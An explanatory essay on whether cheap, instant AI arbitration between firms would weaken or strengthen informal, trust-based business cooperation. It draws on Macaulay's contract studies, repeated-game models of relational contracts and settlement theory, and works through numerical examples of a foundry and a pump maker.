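# How instant, cheap adjudication between agents would change informal cooperation and trust

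## What is cheap adjudication, and what does cooperation rest on without it?

In adjudication, a third party decides a dispute and the decision binds both sides. The third party may be a judge or an arbitrator, a private individual chosen by the parties. A mediator only helps the two sides reach their own agreement. Adjudication has always cost money and time, and most agreements between people or firms never involve it. They hold because the parties expect to deal again, care about their reputations, or share a view of how a decent partner behaves. AI systems that read a contract, sift the evidence and give a reasoned ruling within minutes may soon make adjudication practical for almost any dispute. Whether that would displace the informal supports of cooperation or strengthen them is an open question.

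Suppose a foundry has supplied castings to the same pump maker for twelve years. One batch arrives nine days late, and the pump maker's assembly line is idle for three of those days. The contract has a clause on late delivery, but a lawsuit would take a year or more and could easily cost more than the loss. So the pump maker phones the foundry instead. It can ask for a discount on the next order, hold back part of the payment, give some of its business to a rival foundry, complain to other buyers, or let the matter go. The foundry can apologise and put the next batch at the front of the queue, or it can dismiss the complaint because hardly anyone sues over a nine-day delay.

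With an automated arbiter, an AI system that rules on disputes for a few dollars a case, the pump maker could file on the afternoon the castings arrive and have an award by evening. The foundry could file too, for example if the pump maker changed the drawings at the last minute and then withheld money without good reason. Neither firm would need the other's goodwill to get what it is owed under the contract. The older remedies would remain available, but it is not obvious that anyone would keep using them.

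### Arbitrarily easy arbitration

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes such a system in some detail, under the name "arbitrarily easy arbitration". Forethought, a research group that works on the future of AI, published the piece in April 2026. Contracts, platforms and marketplaces would carry a standard clause that sends disputes to a neutral AI adjudicator, and parties would opt in. The adjudication then has six steps.

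1. The system reads the agreement before anything has gone wrong. It extracts the key terms, and the parties confirm its interpretation. It can also suggest clearer wording, flag terms that may be unenforceable, and keep a public database of precedents, so that a firm can guess how a dispute would end before it signs.
2. When a dispute arises, the system collects documents, transaction logs and messages from the platforms the parties use. It offers each side an interview and a chance to send in more.
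3. It then judges. It builds a model of how the case looks from several standpoints (legal precedent, commonsense morality, each party's own view), simulates a debate where reasonable people would differ, and decides what is fairest.
4. It gives its reasons, with precedents and, where useful, an account of what would have changed the result.
5. As an option, it pays out. The parties have placed money in escrow, meaning that a neutral holder keeps it until the ruling, and the award moves it automatically. A party that has very probably submitted fraudulent evidence pays a small extra sanction.
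6. Either side can appeal. A small fee buys a deeper automated review, a larger one brings in human auditors, and the courts remain as the last resort.

Fast private rulings have precedents, such as the tribunals that American cotton merchants run for themselves, and researchers have begun to test arbiters and contracts on AI agents. A price near zero for everybody would be new. Forethought argues that the risk of expensive arbitration now prevents many deals, and that cheap, fair rulings would make them possible. For example, a pump maker might buy from a foundry it has never heard of. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, has a similar hope for very small bargains, such as paying a street's residents for the right to drive a delivery truck through. Enforcing a deal like that would often cost more than the deal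 is worth, but Krier expects automated escrow and reputation systems to turn most enforcement into a near-instant check.

Forethought also raises the concern that automated coordination may replace social mechanisms without rewarding prosocial behaviour to the same extent, and leave people more selfish and more criminal. It mentions this in one line without developing it. The foundry example suggests how this might happen. The foundry rushes the next batch partly to regain the pump maker's goodwill. If an award has already settled what the foundry owes, it has less reason to rush, and it may also lose the habit of making amends.

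### Six things in the word "cheap"

A ruling can be good in some respects and bad in others. Price is what the parties pay for it, and speed is how long they wait. Accuracy is how well the ruling fits what happened and what the parties agreed. Predictability is how well they can guess the ruling beforehand. An arbiter that always misreads a clause in the same way is predictable but inaccurate. Coverage is how much of the dispute anyone can prove to an outsider, and power is the ability to make the loser pay.

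AI most directly reduces the price of adjudication and the wait for a ruling. In *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract* (1977), the law professor Stewart Macaulay argued that suing would still seldom pay even if lawyers were free and a lawsuit did no harm to the relationship. Under American contract law, the injured firm must act quickly to limit its loss and can recover only the loss that remains. The firm in breach is liable only for losses it clearly accepted responsibility for in advance. Powerful firms also write contracts so that they owe no more than repair or replacement. A fast arbiter would remove delay, another obstacle Macaulay listed, but not these clauses. If the foundry's contract limits the remedy to replacement castings, an arbiter that applies it faithfully will award nothing more.

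Proof is even harder to make cheap. Between 1966 and 1968, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered ninety passenger jets late to Eastern Airlines. Eastern sued in 1970 and won $31.8 million. An appeals court reversed the judgment almost six years after the suit began, partly because Eastern had trouble proving how much it had lost. As Macaulay points out, McDonnell Douglas could hardly deny the loss, since it sold aeroplanes by telling airlines how much money they would make with them. But the amount depended on what Eastern would have earned if the jets had arrived on time. The two firms eventually settled, and Eastern returned nine older jets and leased nine newer ones at a reduced rate.

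Economists call a fact observable if the partners can see it themselves, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party. The pump maker's engineers may know that the foundry has stopped taking care over their work but have no evidence to show a judge. Macaulay cites a British study by Beale and Dugdale in which firms did go to court over serious bad debts, where the sum is fixed and the proof is simple, but far more rarely over disputes about performance. An AI arbiter with access to both firms' messages and machine logs would make some observable facts verifiable, but not all of them. Forethought's list of unsolved problems in April 2026 included conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, judgement in high-stakes cases, and neutrality that outsiders can check. Better models should help with judgement, but they help less with forged delivery notes, which they also make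 easier to produce.

Accuracy is a further difficulty because it depends on what the arbiter is trying to get right. In the 1970s the reactor maker Westinghouse had promised power companies some 80 million pounds of uranium oxide at about $9.50 a pound, and the market price rose to about $40. When the companies sued, Westinghouse could remind them that it had agreed to stretch out their contracts for power plants when they wanted to. Contract law generally ignores such favours, but Macaulay judged them highly relevant to any settlement. An arbiter that looks for the fairest outcome, as Forethought's would, could take them into account, but it would probably be harder to predict than one that kept to the contract's text.

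An arbiter can use escrow to enforce an award only up to the amount deposited. The foundry might deposit the price of a batch, but probably not enough to cover the cost of a customer's idle factory. Any award beyond the escrow is worth something only if a court will enforce it or the loser wants to protect its reputation. Some damage also comes from calling in an arbiter at all, regardless of who the arbiter is or what it can do.

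### How firms manage without a judge

The best-known evidence on that damage comes from Macaulay (1963), *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, which draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers at 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. It found that businessmen often planned their deals with some care but didn't turn to the contract when problems arose. One purchasing agent described the usual practice: "you get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem." All ten purchasing agents who answered a question about cancelled orders expected to be able to cancel freely, paying only for the seller's major expenses, although the law treated cancellation as a breach and entitled the seller to its lost profit as well. All 17 salespeople who answered said they often had to accept this. Five of twelve purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute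 where both sides had lawyers, and none had gone through a trial.

Many of these firms had no usable contract. A maker of packaging checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that in 60 to 75 per cent of them it had failed either to agree terms with the customer or to form a contract at all. It still ran a real risk on each order, because nobody else could use packaging printed with that customer's design.

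Macaulay gave several reasons for this ease. Businesspeople widely accepted two norms, keeping one's commitments and standing behind one's product. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years and could trade favours, such as news of shortages and price rises. Sellers wanted repeat orders. Some buyers issued report cards on their suppliers, and poor grades went to the seller's top management. Firms also heard about each other through credit-rating services, trade associations and country clubs, so treating one customer badly could hurt a firm's reputation with others.

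Turning to the law could also harm a business relationship. A threat to call in a lawyer might cost no more than postage or a telephone call, but Macaulay thought few people could make one without doing some damage. One businessman warned that he would fight back by every means available if a customer threatened to sue, because he refused to be "treated like a criminal". Some firms saw a similar drawback in detailed contracts, because the other side would do only what the contract required and expect the same in return.

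This pattern looks solid, but it may not carry over fully to a world of cheap rulings. Macaulay's sample was small and leaned towards machinery makers, and Macaulay warned that the bias might be considerable. In a later reply to a critic who complained of the missing statistics, reproduced in the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay pointed to many others who had found something similar in very different places. By 1977 Macaulay could list studies with much the same findings from Britain, Japan, Korea, Indonesia, Ethiopia and communist Poland. The reason for the pattern is less certain, because litigation in all these places was slow and expensive as well as hostile. The postage example suggests that the hostility mattered in its own right. But part of the insult in a lawyer's letter may come from the prospect of a long and expensive fight, which a five-dollar ruling does not involve.

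The law still played a part in these relationships. Macaulay noted that a firm's legal position could influence a negotiation even when nobody mentioned it, since claiming an acknowledged right is different from begging a favour. He also reports that Polish managers with economic power often demanded the contract penalty for a breach, then cancelled it at the end of the year if the other enterprise had given no further trouble. This is forbearance, the choice not to enforce a right for the sake of the relationship, and it is possible only when the right could have been enforced.

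### The arithmetic of repeated dealing

Macaulay passes on a rule from a colleague, David Trubek: firms will litigate only if the continuing relationship is worth little to them and the lawsuit promises a relatively high return. Game theory formalizes the first condition. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a version that David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would gain if both helped with both harvests, but whoever gets help first has no reason to return it. So neither helps, and both lose their crops.

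Suppose that each month the foundry either takes full care or cuts corners, and the pump maker either pays promptly and in full or finds a pretext to pay less. Care and full payment count as cooperation. Each firm's monthly payoff is as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| Firm cheats | T = 3 | P = 1 |

In a single month, each partner gets one unit more by cheating than by cooperating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 unit each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

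Repetition changes this. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. It is low if the firm is impatient or if the relationship may well end soon. Suppose each firm cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. A firm that keeps faith earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats earns T once and P ever after:

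T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping faith is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 10 and cheating is worth 7. At δ = 0.25, the figures are about 2.7 and 3.3, so the agreement fails. A harsher threat would not save it, because a firm can always secure at least P, the payoff each side earns once the informal relationship has broken down, by cheating every month. A relational contract is an agreement that holds because of this calculation alone, with no judge to enforce it.

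The calculation holds only if the firms don't know when their dealings will end. If both know which month is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that month, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the month before, and so on back to the first. Real people don't follow this reasoning all the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. But endings matter in business too. Macaulay thought the most common contract case in the appeal courts was a dealer suing the manufacturer that had terminated its franchise, when there was no more business between them to protect.

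Laboratory evidence suggests that a δ above the threshold is necessary for cooperation but does not guarantee it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In these experiments a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, and the probability that it does is δ. For one set of payoffs, with a threshold of one third, they estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts opening-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth, as they learn how much the future matters. In an earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they found that where the theory rules cooperation out, it fades to low levels as players gain experience. But in the pooled data, at δ = 0.5, which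 is above the threshold, estimated cooperation in the fifteenth game is only about half. Each side must also expect the other to try cooperating, and norms and long acquaintance may supply that expectation.

Reputation extends the same logic to partners who seldom meet, because other buyers can punish the foundry if they hear about its conduct. How well this works in a large group depends on who deals with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use, according to the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022).

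### Why it pays to forgive some breaches

So far each firm has known exactly what the other did. But when castings arrive late, the pump maker may not know whether the foundry put a bigger customer first or its furnace broke down. Under the strict rule above, one broken furnace ends twelve years of good business. A milder rule, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that it works poorly when players make mistakes or misread each other. Suppose both firms follow it and the foundry slips once by accident. The next month the pump maker retaliates while the foundry cooperates, the month after that they swap, and so on. Each firm earns 3 and 0 in alternate months, an average of 1.5, when steady cooperation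 would have earned it 2. Only another accident breaks the cycle, and it may leave both firms cheating.

The usual remedy is generous tit for tat, which Player, in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, presents as the more forgiving alternative. It overlooks a breach some of the time. The payoffs in the table show how often it can afford to. Let the pump maker overlook a breach with probability q. A foundry that cheats on purpose gains 1 this month. With probability 1 − q it meets retaliation next month and gets 0 in place of 2 while it makes amends, an expected cost of 2δ(1 − q) in today's terms. Cheating does not pay as long as that cost is at least 1, which means

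q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

At δ = 0.8, the pump maker can overlook up to three breaches in eight without inviting abuse. If both firms are that generous, a feud that starts with an accident lasts fewer than three months on average, counting the month of the accident. At δ = 0.5, the bare threshold, q is zero, so the relationship survives only if neither firm ever overlooks a breach. The firms can afford leniency only when they have more future business at stake than the agreement needs to survive.

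Real firms forgive selectively, not at random. The purchasing agent asks the supplier what went wrong and weighs his answer against those he has given over the past twelve years. A furnace log would help, and an arbiter could read it too. Much of the rest of what the purchasing agent knows is observable but not verifiable, and would be hard to set out in a filing.

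## When does an outside judge weaken an agreement built on trust, and when does it support one?

A judge who can undo part of a breach makes cheating less profitable, which supports an agreement built on trust. But the judge also makes losing that trust less damaging, because two firms that no longer trust each other can still trade on whatever terms the judge can enforce. That weakens the agreement, and either effect can be larger.

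An outside judge can weaken an agreement built on trust only when the partners expect to deal with each other again. Strangers who trade once have no later cooperation to lose. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, points out that better outside enforcement can only help in a one-time deal.

### The enforcement condition

The foundry and the pump maker each earn v_R per round while they trust each other, and either can gain an extra g in one round by cheating. An arbiter takes back a share q of that gain, so the cheat keeps g(1 − q). From the next round on, the trust is gone and each firm earns only the fallback, v_F.

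A firm that keeps faith earns

v_R/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats earns

v_R + g(1 − q) + δv_F/(1 − δ).

Keeping faith is at least as good when the top line is no smaller than the bottom one. Subtracting v_R from both and rearranging gives

g(1 − q) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](v_R − v_F).

The left side is the temptation that remains after the arbiter has acted. The right side is the present value of everything the firm loses when trust ends. When q = 0, this is the old condition for the prisoner's dilemma in different notation.

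The share q is low if the evidence is weak or the loser has little money in escrow, and zero if filing costs more than the claim is worth. A cheap arbiter therefore raises q most for small breaches, such as a nine-day delay. But a better arbiter usually raises v_F too, because it lets firms that distrust each other do more business.

Suppose that g = 20 and v_R = 10, and that without an arbiter the firms earn nothing after a breakdown. The table compares that case with three possible arbiters. Each takes back half the gain from cheating, but they differ in how much trade they can support between the firms after a breakdown.

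| | q | v_F | Temptation | Loss when trust ends, δ = 0.7 | Loss when trust ends, δ = 0.6 | Lowest δ at which trust holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arbiter | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23.3 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Arbiter, poor fallback | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 18.7 | 12 | 0.56 |
| Arbiter, middling fallback | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Arbiter, good fallback | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 4.7 | 3 | 0.83 |

At δ = 0.7, the firms cooperate without an arbiter because cheating would gain a firm 20 and lose it 23.3. This informal agreement fails if an arbiter can support trade worth 8 a round after trust is lost. The arbiter halves the gain from cheating to 10 but reduces the loss to 4.7, so neither firm can rely on the other. They then trade under the arbiter for 8 a round instead of the 10 they earned before. If the same arbiter could support trade worth only 2 a round, the agreement would be safer than it was without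 one, because cheating would gain a firm 10 and lose it 18.7.

Less patient firms have more to gain from an arbiter. At δ = 0.6, they cannot cooperate on trust alone, because a firm that cheats gains 20 and loses only 15 in future earnings. With an arbiter that leaves a poor fallback, cheating gains 10 and loses 12, so the firms can cooperate, and each earns 10 a round instead of nothing.

The middling arbiter changes nothing, whatever the value of q. If v_F = 10q, the left side of the condition is 20(1 − q) and the right side is 10(1 − q) times δ/(1 − δ). The factor 1 − q cancels, so trust holds whenever δ is at least two thirds, as it did with no arbiter. So when the firms start from a fallback of zero, an arbiter strengthens trust if it takes away a larger share of the gain from cheating than it can replace of the relationship's value. If it takes away a smaller share, it weakens trust,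 and if the two shares are equal, it has no effect.

The condition can treat every round alike because, if the parties can pay each other freely, the best relational contract has the same actions and payments in every round. *On the Determinants and Consequences of Informal Contracting* (Gil and Zanarone, 2015) credits this result to MacLeod and Malcomson, and later to Levin (2003). The parties can also pay more to whichever partner is more tempted to break the agreement, so the test for a pair of firms is whether their combined temptation is smaller than the combined value of staying together.

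### Which facts the arbiter can establish

Two arbiters with equal coverage can have opposite effects on trust, depending on what they cover. Suppose the easiest way for the foundry to cheat is to bill for castings it never sent, while the pump maker mostly values careful work that nobody can prove. An arbiter that reads delivery logs then removes most of the temptation to cheat (q is high), but dealings that relied on the arbiter alone would be worth little (v_F is low), so trust grows. If instead most of the value lies in standard castings delivered on time, and the profitable way to cheat is to skimp on checks that leave no record, the same arbiter weakens trust, because it provides a decent fallback and does almost nothing to prevent the cheating.

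Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Contracts*, prove a general version of this. In their model, one party pays the other to work. Both see everything the worker does, but a court can verify only part of it. If either breaks the agreement, trust ends for good, though they can still sign a formal contract on the verifiable part. The resulting condition has the same form as the one above. Making part of the work verifiable reduces the worker's gain from shirking, but it may also raise what the pair can earn without trust, so the set of agreements they can sustain may grow or shrink. It cannot shrink if the verifiable part is worthless on its own, because the pair would still part ways once trust ended.

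Forethought's arbiter is opt-in, so firms that do well on trust could decline it. But their fallback depends on what they would do if trust broke down. At that point both would gain by signing up, so neither could credibly promise never to do so. Schmidt and Schnitzer conclude that, even if contracts cost nothing to write, "the mere possibility of explicit contracts may be harmful". On this reasoning, an arbiter could undermine an agreement between two firms even if neither had ever filed a claim.

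The fallback also includes business with other people. In Gil and Zanarone's model, the pair either uses a purely formal contract or ends the relationship and takes its outside opportunities, whichever is better for the pair. Forethought mainly hopes that cheap arbitration will let firms deal safely with strangers. If it does, a pump maker that has cheated its old foundry can replace it more easily, and so has less reason not to cheat. Masten (2012), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, finds something similar for whole communities of traders. Courts and communities tend to support different kinds of deals, but the existence of courts weakens the community's hold on its members. New deals with strangers also have value, which a full account would weigh against the damage to old partnerships.

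A firm's fallback can be worse than it looks, because a formal contract that runs for years usually depends on informal understandings, such as that the buyer will not raise the target each time the supplier meets it. A firm that has broken one promise may be unable to get anyone to sign such a contract, however good the court. Its fallback is then close to zero, and better enforcement supports trust.

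### The dangerous middle

That last point comes from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, which shows how a good formal contract can destroy an informal one. The paper studies a firm and a worker who can both see how much the worker has contributed, but the contribution is too subtle to prove in court. They can prove a cruder measure, such as the number of units produced. On some days hard work helps the firm but barely raises that number, and on others a little effort raises it a great deal. The measure's distortion is the variance of this mismatch. When distortion is zero, the number is as good as the contribution itself.

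The firm can pay a formal bonus based on the provable number. It can also promise a discretionary bonus for the real contribution, but once the work is done, it is tempted to keep the money. The worker believes the promise only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the future profit the firm would lose by breaking it. If the firm breaks it, the worker never believes such a promise again, but will still work for a formal bonus if the firm can afford one.

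The effect of a less distorted performance measure on trust depends on whether the formal bonus would be profitable by itself. If it would not, a firm that cheats has to shut the job down. A better measure then makes the relationship more valuable without raising what the firm can earn after cheating, so the firm can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus. If the formal bonus would be profitable by itself, the firm can fall back on it after cheating. Each improvement in the measure makes that fallback more profitable, which reduces the discretionary bonus the firm can credibly promise.

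Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a discount rate of 8 per cent per period (a δ of about 0.93), an outside wage of 0.02 and a particular cost of effort. A successful contribution is worth 1 to the firm. The worker always earns just the outside wage, so the firm's profit is the whole gain from the relationship. Their formulas give the following values.

| Distortion of the provable measure | Largest useful discretionary bonus the worker can believe in | Firm's profit per period |
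|---|---|---|
| No provable measure at all | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| 3.17 | 0.74 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

A poor measure is slightly better than none. But as the measure improves from 3.17 to 0.92, the discretionary bonus disappears and profit falls by more than half. The firm then relies on the formal bonus alone and doesn't regain its earlier profit until the measure is nearly perfect.

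At the far end of the table, trust disappears but the partners are no worse off. As q approaches 1 and v_F approaches v_R in the enforcement condition, the gain from cheating and the loss from ending trust both approach zero. Schmidt and Schnitzer reach the same limit by considering the price of a formal contract. If a court can verify all of the work and a contract costs nothing, no informal agreement on that work survives, but the contract delivers everything the agreement did. If the contract costs something, the partners may have to pay for what they once did on trust for free. That loss shrinks towards zero as contracts get cheaper.

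The loss is greatest when the arbiter has just become good enough to make a breakdown tolerable, so neither a near-zero price nor complete coverage is the main danger. In the example with g = 20, δ = 0.7 and q = 0.5, trust fails once the fallback passes about 5.7, when each firm loses 4.3 a round. At a fallback of 8 the loss is 2, and at 9.9 it is 0.1. AI seems likely to cut the price of a ruling well before it can prove how carefully a foundry works. Partners whose business depends on such care could therefore spend a long time with an arbiter that is good enough to undermine trust but not good enough to replace it.

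The theory gives little help in estimating how many real partnerships are in that position. Gil and Zanarone derive the same prediction: cheaper formal contracts should help informal ones if the partners would otherwise part ways after a breach, but could help or hurt them if the partners would continue under a formal contract. As of 2015, they knew of no study that had tested this. A researcher would need to measure the cost of formal contracts and the use of informal ones, and would also need to know what the partners would have done after a breach, even though most of them never had one.

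### Who gets the enforcer to enforce?

All these models assume that a court acts whenever a party proves its case. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, each member of a group decides every round how much to contribute to something that benefits all the others. One member is an enforcer, who can spend effort to hurt a member who shirks. The enforcer gets no direct reward for punishing, but does it because all the members will stop cooperating for good if a shirker goes unpunished.

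The best arrangement depends on how much harm the enforcer can do per unit of effort. If each unit of effort does at least one unit of harm to the offender, the group cooperates most when the enforcer punishes a breach once, as hard as possible, and everyone then goes straight back to cooperating, even with the offender.

Surprisingly, a penalty can deter less when the other members also withdraw cooperation, because the enforcer depends on the group's cooperation too. Suppose the others hold back enough that the offender loses one unit. The enforcer then stands to gain one unit less from doing the job, and so puts one unit less effort into punishing. If that unit of effort would have hurt the offender by more than one unit, deterrence falls overall. If the enforcer is less effective than that, the group should combine the penalty with some withdrawal of cooperation. For instance, the offender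 might contribute for a round while the others hold back. If the group can exclude the offender alone, ostracism works better still.

A group is better off without an enforcer who is ineffective enough, because it loses what that person would otherwise have contributed. According to the paper, this is true whenever the first unit of enforcement effort does at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δk) units of harm, where k is the number of ordinary members beside the enforcer. With ten ordinary members and δ = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.04. This is low, and for patient people or large groups a specialist enforcer is nearly always an improvement.

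Here formal enforcement displaces social punishment for a good reason, and the trust that remains is trust in the enforcer. This reasoning may not carry over to an automated arbiter, because a program that pays awards out of escrow needs no reward for doing so and would pay the same amount even if others shunned the loser. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that social punishment adds to deterrence if formal punishment stays the same. Their argument applies better to whoever has to act when the escrow runs out. For example, a marketplace that is supposed to ban a large customer for ignoring an award will do so only if it expects to lose more business by looking weak than by banning the customer.

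They also argue for rulings on grounds unrelated to the enforcer's pay. If a whole community withdraws cooperation after any breach, one slip or false report can start a general collapse. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if both a member and the enforcer make a mistake.

### If trust can come back

The fallback effect depends on the assumption that trust does not recover after a breach. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the worker never trusts the firm again. They set aside the objection that both sides would gain by reconciling, because theorists had not agreed on how to handle it. Schmidt and Schnitzer let the partners negotiate a new formal contract after a breach, but the old trust does not return. The businessmen Macaulay studied seem to have been more flexible than these models assume.

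One way to relax the assumption is to make the breakdown temporary. Ganuza and Gomez (2015), in *Formal Contracts without Courts*, model a customer who sees whether a project succeeded but not how hard the supplier worked. Because even an honest supplier sometimes fails, the customer suspends business for a fixed time after a failure and then resumes it. Suspensions are costly and honest suppliers suffer them too, so the best length is the shortest that makes shirking unprofitable.

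If trust returns after n rounds, the factor δ/(1 − δ) in the enforcement condition becomes δ(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ), which is smaller because the punishment is shorter. With g = 20, v_R = 10 and δ = 0.7, firms without an arbiter need a breakdown of six rounds to deter cheating. With an arbiter that takes back half the gain and leaves a fallback of 2, three rounds are enough. A firm also loses 8 in each of those rounds instead of 10, so a quarrel that starts by accident does far less damage. If the fallback is 8, no breakdown is long enough to deter cheating.

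The break-even line does not move, because 1 − q cancels as before. An arbiter that damages trust between partners who never forgive will therefore also damage it between partners who forgive after six months, as long as a period without trust is what deters them from cheating.

Ganuza and Gomez describe another way formal terms can help, even when no court will enforce them. The contract can require side tasks, such as monthly progress reports, that a supplier is more likely to complete if it is working hard. In their model, when a project fails, the customer does best to forgive the supplier completely if it did these tasks and to drop it for good if it didn't. An arbiter's findings of fact could help in the same way. If the pump maker learns from a ruling that the furnace really broke down, it has no reason to punish the foundry, whatever the arbiter awards.

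Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, reverse the pessimistic result. In their model, better outside enforcement always complements the informal agreement. The partners can renegotiate everything at the start of each round, including the informal side of the deal, and they always reach an agreement that is good for the pair. A breach therefore doesn't destroy the relationship, but it weakens the offender's position in the next negotiation. The prospect of having to accept a smaller share deters partners from breaching.

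In their main example, the best contract calls for mild monitoring now and intense monitoring in every later round, but the partners agree to return to mild monitoring each time a new round begins. The foundry and the pump maker might likewise sign a contract that has an arbiter inspect every casting, then agree each month to a spot check instead. If the foundry cuts corners, the pump maker can insist on the full inspection until the foundry offers a discount. The harsh terms matter because they apply while the two disagree, although in the model disagreements never last long.

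This also changes the fallback. In the older models, the fallback is the best deal that distrustful partners can get under the law, so any improvement in the law makes it better. In Watson and colleagues' model, the partners write their own terms for a disagreement and can make them as unpleasant as they like. A better arbiter gives them more terms to choose from. Schmidt and Schnitzer would object that the partners will rewrite unpleasant terms as soon as they fall out. The partners in Watson and colleagues' model do rewrite them, but at the offender's expense.

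The disagreement depends on whether a partner who has cheated can restore cooperation by making a financial concession. When the dispute is over money, it often can. For example, Eastern Airlines leased nine new jets from McDonnell Douglas after a years-long lawsuit. A discount is less likely to help when the breach has changed what one side believes about the other's character. In that case the older models are probably the better guide, and a good fallback threatens the partners' relationship.

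## If rulings were almost free, would there be more disputes or fewer?

An arbiter can change how two firms treat each other even if neither files a claim. But firms with a cheap arbiter would presumably file some claims, and each ruling would replace a conversation like the pump maker's phone call to the foundry. A low price increases the number of rulings because the parties have less reason to settle, but a predictable arbiter reduces it by leaving them less to disagree about.

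### Why most disputes settle

William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner worked out the standard model of settlement in the early 1970s. Each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a ruling. Let S be the stake, p_c the claimant's estimate of its own chance of winning, p_d the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and C_c and C_d what a ruling would cost each of them. The claimant will accept any offer of at least p_c S − C_c, and the defendant will pay anything up to p_d S + C_d. So they can settle if

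(p_c − p_d)S ≤ C_c + C_d.

In words, the gap between their expectations, multiplied by the stake, must be no larger than their combined costs.

Suppose the pump maker claims 100 for the late castings and thinks it has a 0.65 chance of winning, while the foundry puts that chance at 0.50. If a ruling costs each firm 10, the pump maker will accept 55 or more and the foundry will pay up to 60, so they can settle. If a ruling costs each firm 1, the pump maker wants at least 64 and the foundry will pay no more than 51, so they go to the arbiter, even though their estimates of the chance of winning haven't changed.

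Cheap rulings also make smaller claims worth bringing. If a ruling costs 10, a claimant with a 0.65 chance of winning has no reason to pursue a claim worth less than about 15. That minimum falls to about 1.5 if the ruling costs 1.

Cheaper rulings can be used more often and still reduce total spending on them. Suppose there are many disputes, each over a stake of 100, and the gap in expectations is spread evenly from −0.3 (both sides are gloomy) to 0.3 (both are hopeful). If a ruling costs each side 10, one dispute in six ends in a ruling, and the two sides together spend an average of 3.3 per dispute on rulings. If it costs each side 1, nearly half end in a ruling, but average spending falls to 0.9.

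In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed an explanation for why some disputes fail to settle. They assumed that each side estimates the merits with some error. When a case is plainly good or hopeless, a small error hardly changes the estimated chance of winning, so both sides expect the same result and settle. In a close case, the same error can turn a likely win into a likely loss. Courts therefore get mostly close cases. A cheap arbiter would get many clearer ones too, because a small difference in expectations would be enough to prevent a settlement.

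Even when neither side is too hopeful, talks can fail because one side knows more about the facts. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) starts from a model in which only the claimant knows how strong the case is. One case in three is strong and would bring an average award of $3.75, and the rest would bring $1.75. Arbitration costs each side 75 cents. The defendant's best offer is $1.00, which claimants with weak cases accept and those with strong cases refuse, so a third of the cases end in a ruling. By the same formulas, the share is still a third when arbitration costs nothing, because the defendant offers $1.75 and claimants with strong cases still refuse. If hidden facts cause most disputes, cheaper arbitration may have little effect on the number of rulings, at least among claims that people already bring.

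### Asking the arbiter in advance

An AI arbiter could tell two firms how it would probably rule before they bring a case, which a judge will not do, and this would cost only another run of the program. If a ruling costs each firm 1 and the stake is 100, the firms can settle only if their estimates of the outcome are within two percentage points of each other. Suppose they submit the same file and the arbiter gives the pump maker a 58% chance of winning. If both believe it, the pump maker will accept at least 57 and the foundry will pay up to 59, so they can settle.

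If both sides knew exactly what the arbitrator thought was fair, the arbitrator would have no cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, credit this point to the economist Vincent Crawford. Neither side would accept less than the arbitrator would award, so they would agree on exactly that and save the fee, and arbitration would "wither away". Ashenfelter and Bloom regard this as a sign that the parties have not learned to bargain, though an outsider might think they had, because they would only be agreeing to a foregone conclusion.

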